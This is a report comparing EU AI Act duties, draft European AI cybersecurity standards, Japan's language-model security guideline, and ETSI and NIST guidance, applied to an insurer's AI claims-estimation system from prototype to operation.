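The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), published on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

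The main reason was a lack of standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU lists in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Without one, it has to work out for itself what an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity means. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the standard on quality management.

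### Whether a prototype needs an assessment

The AI Act requires no risk assessment in the prototype phase. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a system is on the market or in service (ETO AGORA). Recital 25 extends this exemption to work aimed at a product, but the provider of any resulting product must comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

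For a high-risk system, then, the exemption only postpones the requirements. Article 10 requires the provider to know how it collected its training data and where the data came from. A team that kept no records during an exempt prototype phase may be unable to provide this information at release. The exemption also leaves other EU law in force, so the GDPR covers the claims archive as soon as a data scientist copies it.

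Voluntary guidance recommends more at this stage. In November 2023, security agencies from 18 countries published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development. The guidelines recommend access controls for models, data and training pipelines "in research and development as well as deployment", and separate environments for sensitive code and data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). A team that followed this advice would not have put customers' photos on an open notebook server.

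The guidelines divide the work into design, development, deployment and operation, and place threat modelling in design. They have no prototype phase, so a team that experiments before it has a design must decide for itself when to begin threat modelling. The one-page threat model before the first experiment would be a reasonable way to meet this recommendation.

### The trial beside the adjuster

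Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, so the insurer loses the exemption when the model starts to receive new claims. For high-risk systems, Article 9 allows such tests under the rules of Article 60. Among other things, the provider needs a test plan that the authority has approved, the informed consent of the people involved, and supervision by qualified staff who can disregard or reverse the system's output. A test may last six months and be extended for another six.

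These rules probably do not bind the insurer, because they concern high-risk systems. Article 4 does apply, though the Digital Omnibus relaxed it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The insurer could do this by showing the adjuster cases in which the model was badly wrong and explaining how seeing an estimate first may influence her own.

The insurer could also adopt parts of Article 60 voluntarily, such as a written plan, an end date and the adjuster's right to overrule the model. Asking for consent would be fair to customers but would make the trial less informative about fraud, because a fraudster could decline.

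An end date matters for legal reasons too. If the adjuster settles claims with the model's help for two years, an authority could reasonably conclude that the insurer has put the system into service, whatever the insurer calls it. If the system is high-risk, the insurer would then have to meet all the duties for a released product. AIST reaches a similar result in practice by treating a supervised trial as a full lifecycle of its own.

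### What the assessment must cover before release

The European Commission's *Article 9* contains the amended text on risk management. A provider of a high-risk system must run a documented process throughout the system's lifecycle, with four steps:

1. Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
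3. Evaluate further risks that appear in monitoring data after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those it cannot remove, and then inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. The insurer's limit of successful attacks on 1% of claims is a threshold of this kind, although the Act does not set the number.

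Article 9 covers harm to people, such as a leak of customers' photos, which would affect their privacy, a fundamental right. A loss of €560,000 to fraudsters would mainly hurt the insurer, so an assessment that followed only the wording of Article 9 could omit this threat, even though the insurer ranks it highest.

*Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Its fourth paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, such as the one that reusing payments as labels would create.

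### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, is meant to help providers meet Article 15(5). It groups measures for each of the five types of attack by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the attack. It has separate clauses on when in the lifecycle to test, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and which results to accept. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

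The draft does not replace a full assessment. It excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it does not cover a leaked storage key. It also defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, which would exclude a crude painted dent, although the draft's broader definition of evasion would include it. Like STRIDE-AI, the introduction focuses too narrowly on "unauthorized third parties". Another definition, which refers to malicious third parties, is a better guide.

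A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is also dated May 2026. The public could comment on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July, according to the entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft was still under development in October.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave reviewers' comments for the next version. This could speed up publication, but the first edition might contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. The insurer can use the draft as a checklist now, but following it gives no presumption of legal compliance.

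### Japan's guideline for language models

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) published a voluntary guideline on technical measures for AI security in March. It mainly covers large language models and systems that contain them, and excludes AI agents because the ministry considers their technology too unsettled for a stable list of threats and protections. The insurer would therefore find it useful for a hosted model that reads garages' estimates, but less useful for a model that chooses its own tools.

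The ministry concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can attempt both just by entering text. It also describes poisoned data, tampered models and model extraction, which require more preparation or repeated access.

| Role | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Train it to follow safety rules and to give higher-priority instructions precedence |
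| Provider of a service built on it | Put restrictions in the system prompt but keep passwords and keys out; check inputs, outside documents and outputs; give connected software only the permissions it needs |
| Both | Keep audit logs, limit the rate of requests, control developers' access and check the origin of components |

If the insurer used a hosted model, it would be the provider. The ministry advises providers to study what the model's creator discloses and, if useful, run their own tests. It does not use these roles to decide who is legally responsible for an attack. Following the guideline may still benefit a company legally in Japan, because it can help the company show that it kept its data secret, which is one of the conditions for trade secret protection.

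The ministry's annex adds a chapter on image recognition because some attacks on those systems also work on language models that accept images. One protection is to reduce the number of colours in a photo and compare the model's results for the original and the reduced version. If the insurer's estimate fell from €1,400 to €700, someone might have altered the pixels. This check would not catch a painted dent. The team would also have to test it against adaptive attacks. The ministry warns that protections for image recognition may not work for language models.

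### ETSI and NIST

Later documents turned the broad advice of 2023 into more specific requirements. In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. The standards body ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code in April 2025, and then developed a European Standard, EN 304 223. The specification has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from design to end of life. They include threat modelling, security tests before release and new tests after a major update. The specification excludes systems that academics build only for research and never deploy, but this exclusion does not apply to the insurer's prototype, which is meant to become a product. ETSI's baseline is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

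In July 2024, the US agency NIST published SP 800-218A, which adds practices for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models to NIST's framework for secure software development. The 2023 guidelines also follow that framework. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. One covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive models, which is close to what the insurer does. NIST develops such documents through successive drafts, so the team should check an overlay's current status before requiring it in a contract. These documents bind a private European insurer only if it agrees to them in a contract.

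### How often to repeat the assessment and what to record

Article 9 requires "regular systematic review" but gives no interval. The Japanese ministry doesn't set one either, but it suggests reviewing when the underlying model changes or a model learns from new data, and basing the frequency on the system's purpose and the cost. For the insurer, DORA's yearly review is the clearest binding minimum.

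The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it for ten years afterwards. The draft cybersecurity standard lists what the security part of this documentation should contain: the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, protections, tests and instructions for use. The 2023 guidelines add the sources of training data, hashes, known ways the system can fail, how long to keep data and how often to review the system.

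The insurer's record of origins, test results and signed risk acceptance would cover much of this. However, an auditor cannot certify the system against some of these documents. The NCSC, for example, says its machine learning principles are not a checklist or a complete framework for grading a system.

### The four stages compared

| Stage | AI Act: binding, high-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2023 guidelines: voluntary | Japan's 2026 guideline: voluntary | ETSI baseline: voluntary |
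|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions | Threat model at design; protected research environment | No separate stage; controlled access for developers | Threat model at design |
| Main development | Risk management process; tests as appropriate | Supplier checks; records of data, models and prompts | Training against malicious instructions; checks on data and components | Supply chain security; documentation |
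| Release | Tests against thresholds set in advance; acceptable residual risk | Security evaluation; known limits explained to users | Checks on inputs and outputs; limited permissions; simulated attacks | Security tests |
| Operation | Regular review, using monitoring data | Logs, monitoring and managed updates | Review after a model change or new training | New tests after major updates |

The four documents broadly agree on checking components, looking for weaknesses before release and reviewing the system later. They differ most on the prototype stage, where the binding law requires least. The insurer should therefore base its first-day assessment on the GDPR and the 2023 guidelines instead of waiting for the AI Act to apply.

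They also cover changes to the model more fully than changes to its authority. For example, neither of the occasions on which the Japanese ministry suggests a review would apply when the insurer stops using the adjuster. The insurer's own list of triggers covers this change, and DORA's rule on major changes to processes gives the insurer a legal reason to reassess.
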